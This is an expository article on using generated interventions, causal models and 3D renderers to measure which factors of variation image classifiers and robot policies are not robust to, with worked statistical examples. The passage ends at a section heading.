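# Using generated interventions to find the factors a model is not robust to, and what causal representation learning adds

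## Factors of variation, interventions, and what an ordinary test set cannot show

Testers use generated interventions to find out which input properties a machine learning model depends on when it should not. A tester produces inputs that differ by design in a single property, such as the background of a photograph, the make of the scanner behind an X-ray image or the tone of an email, and observes the effect on the output of the model being tested (the target model). The tool that produces the inputs, called the generator, can be a renderer, an image editor or a language model. A tester can change a property only after a person or an algorithm has identified it. Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, is relevant because it tries to recover such properties, and the causal relations among them, from raw data such as pixels.

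Most of the standard examples come from image classification. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, usually with a probability for each possible label. Developers fit it to a training set of labelled examples, then check it on a held-out test set of examples they kept out of training. They usually split one collection at random, so both sets follow the same probability distribution (the i.i.d. setting, for "independent and identically distributed"). A high test score is then evidence that the classifier will do well on further data of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence under distribution shift, when the data in use follow a different distribution from the training data.

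The loss in accuracy can be large. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. It trained a classifier on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of the animals in new photographs from those locations and 41.04% in photographs from nine other locations, although the region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each photograph to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. More recent models also lose accuracy in new places. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) fitted a small adapter to CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and captions, using African camera-trap images. The adapted model reached 84.77% accuracy on images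 from Africa and 16.17% on images from America. The species, background and light all changed between the two sets, so these figures don't show which change caused the drop.

### Equal scores, different failures

One common cause of such failures is shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails under harder conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). An i.i.d. test set has the same regularities, so all three rules do well on it. The network had learned position,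 and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere in the frame. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

Making models larger has not eliminated shortcut learning. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that pairs normal images with misleading ones for large vision-language models, describes it as still hard to mitigate when training supplies correct answers without the reasons for them.

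Sometimes a classifier can only get the best score by using a shortcut. If surgeons have inked the skin around lesions they think are cancerous, for example, the ink carries information that the lesion itself may not. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this from failures due to underspecification. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data. To test for this, they trained a ResNet-50 image network on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices made in training. The fifty copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged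 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones. The researchers found the same pattern in a model that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, where ten copies varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

The effect is starker in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech model six times, again varying only the seed. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the audiobook corpus they had trained on, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a corpus of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The run that did best on LibriSpeech did worst on Common Voice, so a developer choosing by held-out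 score would have picked it. The contrast was milder for three runs of a larger model in the same family, which differed by up to 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. A weakness may therefore be present in one trained copy and absent from others, so a tester has to examine the exact model that will be deployed.

### Factors and causal models

To say what a model is sensitive to, one needs a way of speaking about the situation behind an input. The usual picture is

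x = g(z), with z = (z₁, …, zₙ).

Here x is the photograph, z lists the facts about the scene that determine how it looks (which animal, how far away, on what ground, in what light), and g is the process by which light and camera turn those facts into pixels. Each entry of z is a factor of variation, a property of the situation that can change separately from the others. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, also assume that a few meaningful factors of variation describe each high-dimensional observation. The entries of z are latent, meaning that the data contain x but not z. Researchers call g the mixing function because a single pixel may depend on several factors at once, such as the cow's coat, the sun and the exposure. A target model f receives only x, so its output is f(g(z)). The sensitivity of f to the ground is how much f(g(z)) changes when only the ground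 entry of z changes.

The equation leaves open how the factors come by their values. Much work on factors assumes that they are statistically independent, and Sauer and Geiger object that in real collections some factors go together and some combinations never occur. A structural causal model can represent this. It has one assignment per variable,

Sⱼ := fⱼ(PAⱼ, Uⱼ),

where PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Sⱼ (its parents) and Uⱼ for noise, that is, for whatever else bears on Sⱼ. The noise terms are independent of one another, and replacing one assignment leaves the rest intact. A small model of cow photographs might read:

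- place := U₁ (a farm or a coast)
- ground := f₂(place, U₂)
- distance := f₃(place, U₃)
- photograph := g(ground, distance, U₄)

Such a model lets us distinguish observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Observing means selecting the photographs that happen to have sand in them. Since sand is more common at the coast, these photographs also reflect the distances that are usual there. Intervening means replacing the assignment for ground with a constant, written do(ground := sand). Place and distance keep their own assignments, so the mix of near and far cows stays the same. A counterfactual is how one particular photograph would have looked with grass under the same cow, in the same pose, under the same clouds. To compute it, we keep every noise term at the value that produced the photograph, change the ground and generate the image again. The original and the altered version form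 a counterfactual pair. Sauer and Geiger do this inside a generator, where they know the noise because they sampled it. With a photograph from a real camera, we must first infer the noise from the pixels, which is much harder.

The average change in accuracy under an intervention can hide how many predictions changed. If changing the ground lowers accuracy by 2 points, the model may have gone from right to wrong on two photographs in a hundred, or from right to wrong on twelve and from wrong to right on ten others. Comparing the predictions for each photograph before and after the change distinguishes these cases.

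### A worked case of confounding

The cow on the beach has been a stock example since Beery and colleagues ran photographs through a commercial recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture the service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99; for a cow by the sea its five top labels included water and beach, and no cow. It is tempting to conclude that the sand or the water did the damage. Some invented numbers show why a test set alone cannot settle that. Let a classifier have these accuracies on photographs of cows:

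| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 96% | 70% |
| Sand | 94% | 68% |

Suppose that 90% of the grass photographs show the cow near, and only 10% of the sand photographs do. A tester would then observe an accuracy of 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4% on grass and 0.1 × 94 + 0.9 × 68 = 70.6% on sand. Anyone who sorted the test set by ground alone would see this gap of 22.8 points and report a severe weakness on sand. Yet in either column of the table, changing only the ground from grass to sand lowers accuracy by just 2 points. The other 20.8 points come from distance, because the share of near cows differs by 80 percentage points between the two groups and accuracy is 26 points higher on near cows than on far ones (0.8 × 26 = 20.8). This is confounding, in which two factors vary together in the data and the effect of one is mistaken for the effect of the other. A developer misled by it would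 collect more photographs of cows on sand, although the classifier needs more photographs of distant cows.

With the full table, the remedy is arithmetic. If grass and sand photographs are equally common, half of all the cows are near, and setting the ground by intervention gives 83% on grass and 81% on sand. But the calculation needs all four cells. If every cow on grass had been near and every cow on sand far, two cells would be empty. Reweighting the existing photographs could not fill them, so we would need new inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trace underspecification to the same kind of gap: the training data contain too few of the cases that would distinguish a sound rule from a spurious one.

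The answer also depends on the causal model. In the model above, place drives both ground and distance. If sand itself made photographers stand further back, do(ground := sand) would change the distances too, and all 22.8 points would be a true effect of the ground, mostly through distance. To measure only the 2 points that don't come through distance, a tester would then also have to hold distance fixed. A reported result therefore needs to include which factors were held fixed.

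### Where the missing inputs can come from

Testers can photograph some of the images they need, given enough time. They generate the rest with renderers or learned image generators. Three kinds of learned generator appear repeatedly in the literature.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an image to a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, and a decoder, which maps such a list to an image. To generate a new image, we draw a list at random and run only the decoder.

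A generative adversarial network, or GAN, takes a list of random numbers and returns an image in one pass. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, such as "ostrich".

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps, commonly guided by a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, is a well-known example.

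The internal numbers of such a model are also latent variables, but training on unlabelled images alone does not in general guarantee that any one of them corresponds to the ground or the distance. Generators also inherit the gaps in their training data. Sauer and Geiger point out that a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits in which every zero is red cannot produce the green zero a tester would want.

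Instead of generating images, testers can have people label the factors in existing photographs. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt et al., 2022) did this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images. A trained annotator compared each image with three typical images of its class and marked which of sixteen factors set it apart, including pose, background, lighting, size and texture. These labels make it possible to compare how often each factor appears among a model's errors with how often it appears overall. For a Vision Transformer with 84% accuracy, differences in texture, occlusion and subcategory (such as a breed of dog) were about twice as common among the errors as overall. Because every image is real, the tester doesn't have to wonder whether a generator's faults affected the results.

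Annotating factors by hand is laborious, since a person has to study every image, and it leaves gaps in coverage. Annotators ticked pose on 39,862 of the validation images and brighter lighting on 95. Sixteen factors that are each present or absent allow 65,536 combinations, which is more than the number of validation images even before those images are divided among a thousand classes. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) object to annotation generally because the number of images needed to cover every combination grows exponentially with the number of factors. Marking factors also does not separate their effects. The sample form in *ImageNet-X* shows a cow in the water at a beach, with six factors ticked, including background and small size. If a model misses that cow, any of the six could be the cause.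 Idrissi and colleagues pick one main factor per image by matching the ticks against the annotator's written description, but this identifies the most striking difference, which may well not be the one that caused the error.

Generating images spares the tester from sorting through existing photographs, but the tester must still produce an input in which only the chosen factor differs, and must know which factors to try. Human judgement is an uncertain guide to which factors to try. When the *ImageNet-X* annotators described differences in one word of their own, the twenty most common words all fell under the sixteen factors on the form. This suggests that the form covers the differences people notice, but networks can also respond to differences people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each ImageNet class its own JPEG compression setting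 and applied it to a varying share of that class's training images. The larger the share, the more a change in compression alone affected the trained network's classification of an image. Such links also arise without an experimenter. In a large collection of web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The sixteen factors include neither compression nor focal length.

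## How sensitivity to a factor is measured

Once a tester has chosen a factor, such as JPEG compression or the ground under a cow, the quantity to estimate is the average change in the target model's output when the factor takes one value rather than another:

E[f(x) | do(factor := a)] − E[f(x) | do(factor := b)].

E is the average over the scenes of interest, and f(x) may be the probability that the model assigns to one class. A tester can also replace that probability with the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse, or with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the 1-or-0 score, the difference is a change in accuracy.

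Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, call this difference the causal concept effect when the factor is something people can name, such as the presence of a car. They contrast it with the same formula without the do-operator, E[f(x) | car] − E[f(x) | no car], which compares images that contain a car with images that don't. This comparison can be confounded. If cars and bicycles often appear together, a bicycle classifier that ignores cars will still give higher average scores to images with cars.

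Goyal and colleagues measured the discrepancy on drawings of a single red or green bar, which a classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. Redrawing each bar in the other colour gave a causal effect of 0.00, while comparing red bars with green ones gave 0.21. Almost all of that 0.21 comes from the mix of bars, because even a perfect classifier would answer "horizontal" for 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red, the classifier used colour. The causal effect was 0.58, and the simple comparison gave 1.00.

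In the causal model that Goyal and colleagues use, an intervention changes one concept and leaves all others unchanged, even those it would normally influence. In the cows-on-sand example, the causal concept effect is therefore always the 2 points measured with distance held fixed. The definition also assumes that a tester can change one concept alone, which is impossible when two concepts are mutually exclusive.

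Nobody can redraw a real photograph exactly, so Goyal and colleagues also estimated the effect with a variational autoencoder that takes the concept as an extra input. In a version of the bar data where the true effect was 0.39, pairs of newly generated images gave an estimate of 0.44, while encoding existing images and regenerating them in the other colour gave 0.04. The researchers propose two checks. The class label, treated as a concept, should have a large effect, and a dummy concept assigned at random should have almost none. On coloured digits, the estimated effect was 0.152 for the label, where the maximum was about 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy concept. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but they could still be wrong if they pass both.

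Comparisons on observed data are still useful for deciding what to test. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with cues that are associated with a label. For each cue, it takes the training texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often on them than on texts without the cue. It generates counterfactual texts, a more demanding step, only for the cues that pass this check. Because the associated label is wrong for all the texts selected for a cue, the classifier can't be predicting it there simply because it is correct. Other properties that accompany the cue can still make the classifier seem sensitive to it when it isn't, or hide a real effect so that the cue is dropped too early.

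### Choosing a measure

The simplest measure is the change in accuracy. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to alter one part of a photograph's caption and an image editor to change the photograph to match. On fifteen ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 scored 79.86% on the originals and 74.01% on the edited images, a drop of 5.85 points. This drop is the difference between the two sets' averages, which may weight the same photographs differently because filters remove some edits and one photograph can yield several.

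An edit can also make a model less certain without changing its answer. To detect this, Prabhu and colleagues measure the absolute change in the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. By this measure, background edits had the largest effect of the five types they tried. Absolute changes don't cancel when averaged. If an edit raises the probability by 0.05 on half the images and lowers it by 0.05 on the rest, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 0.05. But any small disturbance from the image editor also adds to the absolute average, so a tester needs to measure the average absolute change for an edit that should do nothing, such as regenerating the photograph with its original caption.

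For a factor with many values, *Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation* (Paul and Burlina, 2022) splits the values into ten bins, computes accuracy in each bin, and subtracts the lowest accuracy from the highest. This gap can't be negative, and chance alone makes it positive. If a model's true accuracy is 85% in all ten bins and each bin holds 200 separate images, the expected gap is nearly 8 points. With about 10,000 images per bin, the number Paul and Burlina generated for their traffic-sign classifier, it falls to about 1 point.

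A model can also have a small gap because it is equally bad at every value of the factor. Paul and Burlina therefore score a repaired model by a weighted sum of two improvements, λ × (reduction in the gap) + (1 − λ) × (gain in overall accuracy), where λ sets how much the gap counts. They also report the accuracy at the worst value.

Worst-group accuracy extends that last measure to groups that combine a factor with the correct label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, used it on a task where a model judges whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. In the training data, second sentences with negation words such as "not" are much more often contradictions. They grouped the examples by correct answer and by whether the second sentence had a negation word, then measured accuracy on the worst group.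 Models penalised too heavily for using negation gave the same answer to every example and had a worst-group accuracy of 0.

Measured sensitivity depends on which groups the tester forms. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), a search algorithm found groups of chest X-rays with accuracy below 60%, although most groups reached about 90%. Grouping by the recorded patient data had not revealed them. Because these groups were observed rather than created by intervention, low accuracy in one doesn't identify the factor responsible.

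Accuracy is a poor measure for rare conditions. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. One of their test sets had 300 positive images out of 9,244, so a classifier that never reported pneumonia would be right 96.8% of the time. They instead used average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks positive images above negative ones. Because this measure also depends on the share of positives, they matched that share across the sets they compared. Average precision fell when they moved classifiers to images from one make of scanner and rose when they moved classifiers to images from the other. Sensitivity to a factor can therefore appear as an improvement, which a tester who looks only for drops will miss.

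### A paired example, and the flips behind an average

Suppose a tester has 200 images and makes one edited version of each. The target model is right on 180 of the originals and on 150 of the edited versions:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 148 | 32 |
| Wrong before | 2 | 18 |

Accuracy drops by 15 points, from 90% to 75%. To estimate how much the choice of images could have affected this figure, we score each image −1 if the model's prediction went from right to wrong (32 images), +1 if it went from wrong to right (2 images) and 0 otherwise (166 images). The scores have a mean of −30/200 = −0.15 and a mean square of 34/200 = 0.17, so their standard deviation is √(0.17 − 0.15²) ≈ 0.384. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of about 0.027, or 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is therefore 15 ± 1.96 × 2.7 points, or 9.7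 to 20.3 points.

Suppose the tester had used two unrelated sets of 200 images and found the same accuracies. The standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points. To get back to 2.7 points, the tester would need about 376 images in each set.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives both formulas for two language models that answer the same questions. The formulas also apply to one model and two versions of each image. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) attributes the gain from pairing to the covariance between the two scores. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and an image that is easy before an edit is usually still easy afterwards. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired version where practical, with an adjustment when items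 come in related groups. Several edits of one photograph form such a group, and counting them as separate images would usually make the standard error too small.

If 180 of 200 images are classified correctly before the edit and 150 after it, between 0 and 20 could have changed from wrong to right, and 30 more than that from right to wrong. At the upper end, 20 change to right and 50 to wrong, for a total of 70. The drop is still 15 points, but the paired standard error rises to 4.0 points. This is larger than it would be for two unrelated sets of images, because the scores before and after the edit are negatively correlated.

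A factor's average effect can be zero even when changing the factor changes every output. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example with two independent fair coins, one for the factor and one for everything else. The output is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Half the outputs are 1 whichever value the factor takes, so its average effect is zero, yet changing the factor flips every output. A report of a paired test should therefore give the number of flips in each direction along with the drop.

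### Errors that no model could avoid

Some edits leave no certain answer. If a tester darkens photographs until huskies and wolves look the same, even the best possible classifier will mislabel some of them. Metzen and colleagues allow for this by ranking groups of images according to

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z).

Here R_f(z) is the target model's average loss on group z. R_B(z) is the baseline risk, the loss that would remain if a classifier predicted the true probability of every label for each image in the group. Only the difference, R_f(z) − R_B(z), is attributed to the model.

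The true probabilities are unknown, so Metzen and colleagues can't calculate the baseline. Instead, they choose groups in which every image should clearly belong to one class, and treat the baseline risk as negligible. A text-to-image generator sometimes breaks this assumption by producing an image without the requested object. They use the median loss instead of the mean so that a few such images don't dominate the result. But the median loss can be close to zero even when a model fails completely on 40% of a group, if it does well on the rest.

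To check the labels, Prabhu and colleagues asked fifteen people to judge a sample of fifty edited images. On average, the raters found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. In one failure, the edit replaced the typewriter in a photograph labelled "space bar" with a stapler. The researchers consider such cases too rare to matter much, but they could explain most of the 5.8-point drop in accuracy. The ResNet-50 was right on about 80% of the original images, so if it failed on every edited image whose label no longer fitted, its accuracy would fall by about 4 points.

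In the paired example, suppose reviewers find that 10 of the 200 edited images no longer show the labelled object, and that all 10 are among the 32 whose answers changed from right to wrong. Removing those pairs leaves 170 right answers out of 190 before the edit and 150 out of 190 after it, so the drop in accuracy shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10.5. The reviewers should not see the model's answers while they judge, because seeing them may make the reviewers more willing to excuse its mistakes.

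### Which factors should leave the output unchanged

A large effect is a defect only if the factor shouldn't matter, and measuring the effect can't show whether it should. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, begins with a case where few people would argue that the factor should matter. Researchers submitted identical CVs for a laboratory manager's job under the name John or Jennifer, and faculty members favoured John.

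A patient's recorded sex is harder to judge because it may bear on the diagnosis. A disease may be more common in one sex, or look different on a scan. Stammel and colleagues used a generator to alter chest X-rays by changing the recorded sex. They caution that the resulting images may differ in anatomy, in how the X-ray was taken and in cues that a classifier uses as shortcuts. A change in the classifier's output therefore shows sensitivity to a mixture of these differences, and some of that sensitivity may be medically justified. Requiring equal accuracy for both sexes doesn't resolve this. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real disparities between them.

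Veitch and colleagues define the requirement precisely. X(z) is the input as it would have been if the factor had taken the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to the factor if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′, except perhaps on a set of cases with probability zero. This is stricter than requiring an average effect of zero, because it applies to each input separately. They write that the analyst has to judge whether to require it in each application.

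Invariance can also discard useful information. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a model predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will find it helpful, and the factor is the reviewer's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A model invariant to sentiment can't use the detail that enthusiasm produced. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model leaves out such information even when it would improve predictions in every setting.

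They also ask whether a developer can train for invariance without counterfactual pairs. An invariant model must satisfy certain statistical conditions that the developer can test on ordinary data, and which condition applies depends on whether the label affects the text or the text affects the label. When a model predicts a review's star rating, the reviewer's rating shapes the text, so among reviews with the same rating, the predictions should have the same distribution for every value of the factor. When a model predicts helpfulness votes, the text shapes the votes. If the factor and the votes are associated only through a common cause, the predictions should have the same distribution for every value of the factor across all reviews, whatever their votes. Fairness researchers call the first condition equalized odds and the second demographic parity.

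Veitch and colleagues tested this by marking the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the marks were associated with the rating. They penalised a classifier during training for violating one condition or the other, then switched the marks. At best, 1.4% of predictions flipped with the condition that suited the data and 2.8% with the other. In another test, on real reviews, they swapped positive and negative adjectives, and the wrong condition made one classifier more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

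Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans show that, in general, no set of such conditions guarantees that any given share of predictions will stay the same when a factor changes. For example, if half of a model's yes-or-no outputs are "yes" at each value of the factor, the data fit both a causal model in which changing the factor would flip no outputs and the two-coin model, in which it would flip all of them.

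Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the factor doesn't affect. Exceptions require an exact coincidence. Suppose the factor adds 2 to a number, and the model's answer depends only on whether that number is even. The factor never changes the answer, but it would if it occasionally added 1 instead. If the factor affects every variable, the only invariant models are almost always those that give the same answer to every input.

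That second result matters less in practice because it concerns exact invariance, and most testers would accept a model whose prediction flips on one image in a hundred. The missing guarantee is a more serious problem, because a classifier may satisfy the right condition on a large test set and its predictions may still flip often. To establish that the flip rate is low, a tester has to generate the pairs and count the flips.

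## Generators with known controls: 3D renderers and causal image models

Counting flips requires pairs of inputs that differ in one factor. A 3D renderer, the kind of program that draws scenes for films and video games, can produce such pairs because a written description of the scene determines the whole image. In the notation x = g(z), the description is z and the renderer is g, so the tester knows both. To move a lamp, the tester changes the numbers for the lamp, keeps those for the object and the camera the same, and renders the scene again.

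The scene description includes a mesh, which gives an object's shape as points joined by flat faces, and a texture, which gives the colour and pattern of its surface. It also includes an environment, which supplies the surroundings and often the light, and a camera with a position, an angle and a zoom. The renderer uses these to compute the colour of every pixel. The tester then passes the image to the target model and stores the output with the scene's parameters, so each prediction has an exact record of the factors used to generate its image.

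### What a renderer can uncover

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, testing software based on the renderer Blender. A user supplies meshes and environments, chooses which parameters may vary and how far, and picks a rule for selecting scenes, such as a regular grid. The software renders the scenes, runs the target model and logs the results. The researchers tried it on a ResNet-18, a small image network with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, using objects from sixteen ImageNet classes.

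They first varied the background. Across twenty environments, average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. They then rendered a coffee mug in all 408 of their environments. The network did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, although it should have done best indoors if it relied on a mug's usual surroundings. The best backgrounds tended to be plain, and accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges. In these scenes each environment also lit the object, so changing the environment changed both the background and the lighting.

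Textures had a larger effect. Leclerc and colleagues covered household objects and fruit in the skins of seven animals, such as zebras and crocodiles. On images the network had classified correctly, the new textures reduced accuracy by 90–95%, and the predictions usually followed the texture instead of the shape.

Another experiment began with the unexpected finding that the network was less accurate on the mug when its inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the network was using the drink to recognise the mug. They wrote a new control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The prediction stayed the same across all mixtures for only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" the most likely answer, while adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket". One researcher went from the hypothesis to these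 results in less than a day.

Flaws in the rendering could also cause such errors. To check, Leclerc and colleagues modelled a real room and, for each object, chose five rendered scenes that the network got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated these scenes with physical objects and photographed them. The network was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Chance agreement would have been about 50%, because half of the chosen renderings were failures. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill than for simpler ones, probably because 3D scanning does not capture reflective surfaces well. The researchers had also adjusted the textures by hand, so agreement might have been lower with a less careful model of the room.

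### Separating the factor from the rendering

A network trained on photographs may do badly on rendered images regardless of which factor the tester changes. *PUG* (2023) used Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, to render 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, varying one factor at a time. A ResNet-50 with 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet photographs scored 29.5% on the images with varied backgrounds and 13.6% on those with varied lighting. A Swin transformer with 83.6% accuracy on the photographs scored 42.0% and 19.1%. Among the models tested, ImageNet accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy on the rendered images. The scores on rendered images include any effect of rendering itself, so to find how much of the ResNet-50's failure was due to the lighting, a tester would compare the 13.6% with its accuracy on the same objects rendered under ordinary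 lighting.

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, dealt with this by comparing each network with itself. Their Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset has 272,000 images of 92 objects in a kitchen, under 27 kinds of lighting. In different parts of the dataset, they turned the object, moved the camera around it, raised the camera from level to overhead, shrank the object, or slid another object in front of it. For each kind of change they chose an easy reference condition, such as the object at full size, and computed

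conserved share = (scenes right both at the reference and after the change) / (scenes right at the reference).

A scene counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five top answers.

They compared two network designs, ConvNeXt and Swin, in five pairs with similar sizes and ImageNet accuracies. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, and Swin is a transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another. On average, ConvNeXt kept more of its correct answers when the object turned or the camera moved. When the object shrank, ConvNeXt was well ahead in three pairs. In the other two, the designs did about equally well, though Swin was slightly ahead on very small objects. Swin was also slightly better when another object blocked the view, mainly when it hid the most. Larger networks and networks trained on more data were more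 robust in both designs, but even the best one kept only about 73% of its correct answers when the camera looked straight down.

Moving the camera around the object also changed the light. Many of the lighting environments had a bright window behind the object, so the object appeared lit from the front when the camera was on the far side. Ruiz and colleagues therefore also turned the object in front of a fixed camera. ConvNeXt's lead shrank in this second test, which suggests that part of its advantage in the first came from handling light better.

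The conserved share can mislead when one network is much more accurate at the reference. Suppose that network A is right on 90 of 100 reference scenes and keeps 63 of them after a change, a share of 70%. Network B is right on 60 and keeps 45, or 75%. B has the higher share, but A may have kept 51 of the 60 scenes that B got right at the reference, or 85%, and only 12 of the 30 harder scenes that B got wrong. Comparing the networks only on scenes that both get right at the reference removes this bias. Ruiz and colleagues limited it by choosing easy references. With objects at full size, the largest Swin had the right label among its top five for 90.5% of scenes and the largest ConvNeXt for 93.8%.

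### Renderers and simulators in 2025 and 2026

All of these scores belong to networks from 2023 or earlier. Later work has extended the method to more objects and other kinds of model. For *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,618 meshes from 560 ImageNet classes. They compared twenty image classifiers on 100 of these classes, rendering 5,000 images of each mesh while varying nine factors: the camera's distance, roll and two viewing angles, the light's power and two angles, and the background's hue and saturation. They used regression to estimate how strongly each factor affected recognition. The camera's distance and elevation caused the most failures in nearly every network, whatever its accuracy on ImageNet.

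Such a ranking depends on the ranges the tester chooses. Galella and colleagues varied the camera's distance from 1 to 8 in the renderer's units, and a narrower range would probably have made distance matter less. The ranges can even make an object look defective. To check the meshes, the researchers searched for a view of each one that a standard network recognised. Five meshes failed, mostly long objects such as a bullet train, which covered too few pixels even at the closest permitted distance. When they let the camera come closer, a network recognised all five.

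*PUG* tested vision-language models, which relate images to text, on scenes with two animals side by side. A model had to choose between a correct caption, such as one placing an elephant on the left and a camel on the right, and the same caption with the animals swapped. CLIP and other early models chose correctly 53–56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *SynDORBench* (2026) uses Blender to test large vision-language models, varying distance, viewpoint and time of day. It places only one person in each scene, because in a crowd a distant person is also more likely to be hidden behind someone else. It balances each factor separately and also tries to avoid over-representing particular combinations, because separate balance does not prevent confounding. For example, half the images could show a person nearby and half could be in daylight, yet every nearby person could be in daylight.

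Robot policies suit such tests because researchers already evaluate them in simulators. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven factors in a set of simulated tasks to test vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of the original tasks, 92.4% with new background textures and 85.8% with new lighting, but only 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% with the robot's arm in a different starting position. Another, π₀, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position.

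Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 15.6 points, less than most of the other changes did. Fei and colleagues then deleted the instructions, and on one group of tasks the success rate hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, because policies tended to carry out the original task. Rewording had a relatively small effect largely because OpenVLA-OFT made little use of the text. *Colosseum V2* (2026), another simulator test, includes both paraphrased instructions, which should leave the robot's behaviour unchanged, and instructions taken from a different task, which should change it.

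At least one newer policy still has the weakness to camera position. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), new lighting, new backgrounds and sensor noise each lowered the success rate of a policy called w²VLA by less than 2 points on the tests from *LIBERO-Plus*. Moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

A policy can also look more robust than it is when a simulator leaves some of the policy's inputs unchanged. Many robots have a second camera on the wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. Such a policy may cope with a moved main camera by relying on the wrist view. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore masks the wrist view during both training and testing.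 This isolates the effect of the main camera, but the success rates cannot be compared with those from ordinary tests.

### Changing an attribute of a real image

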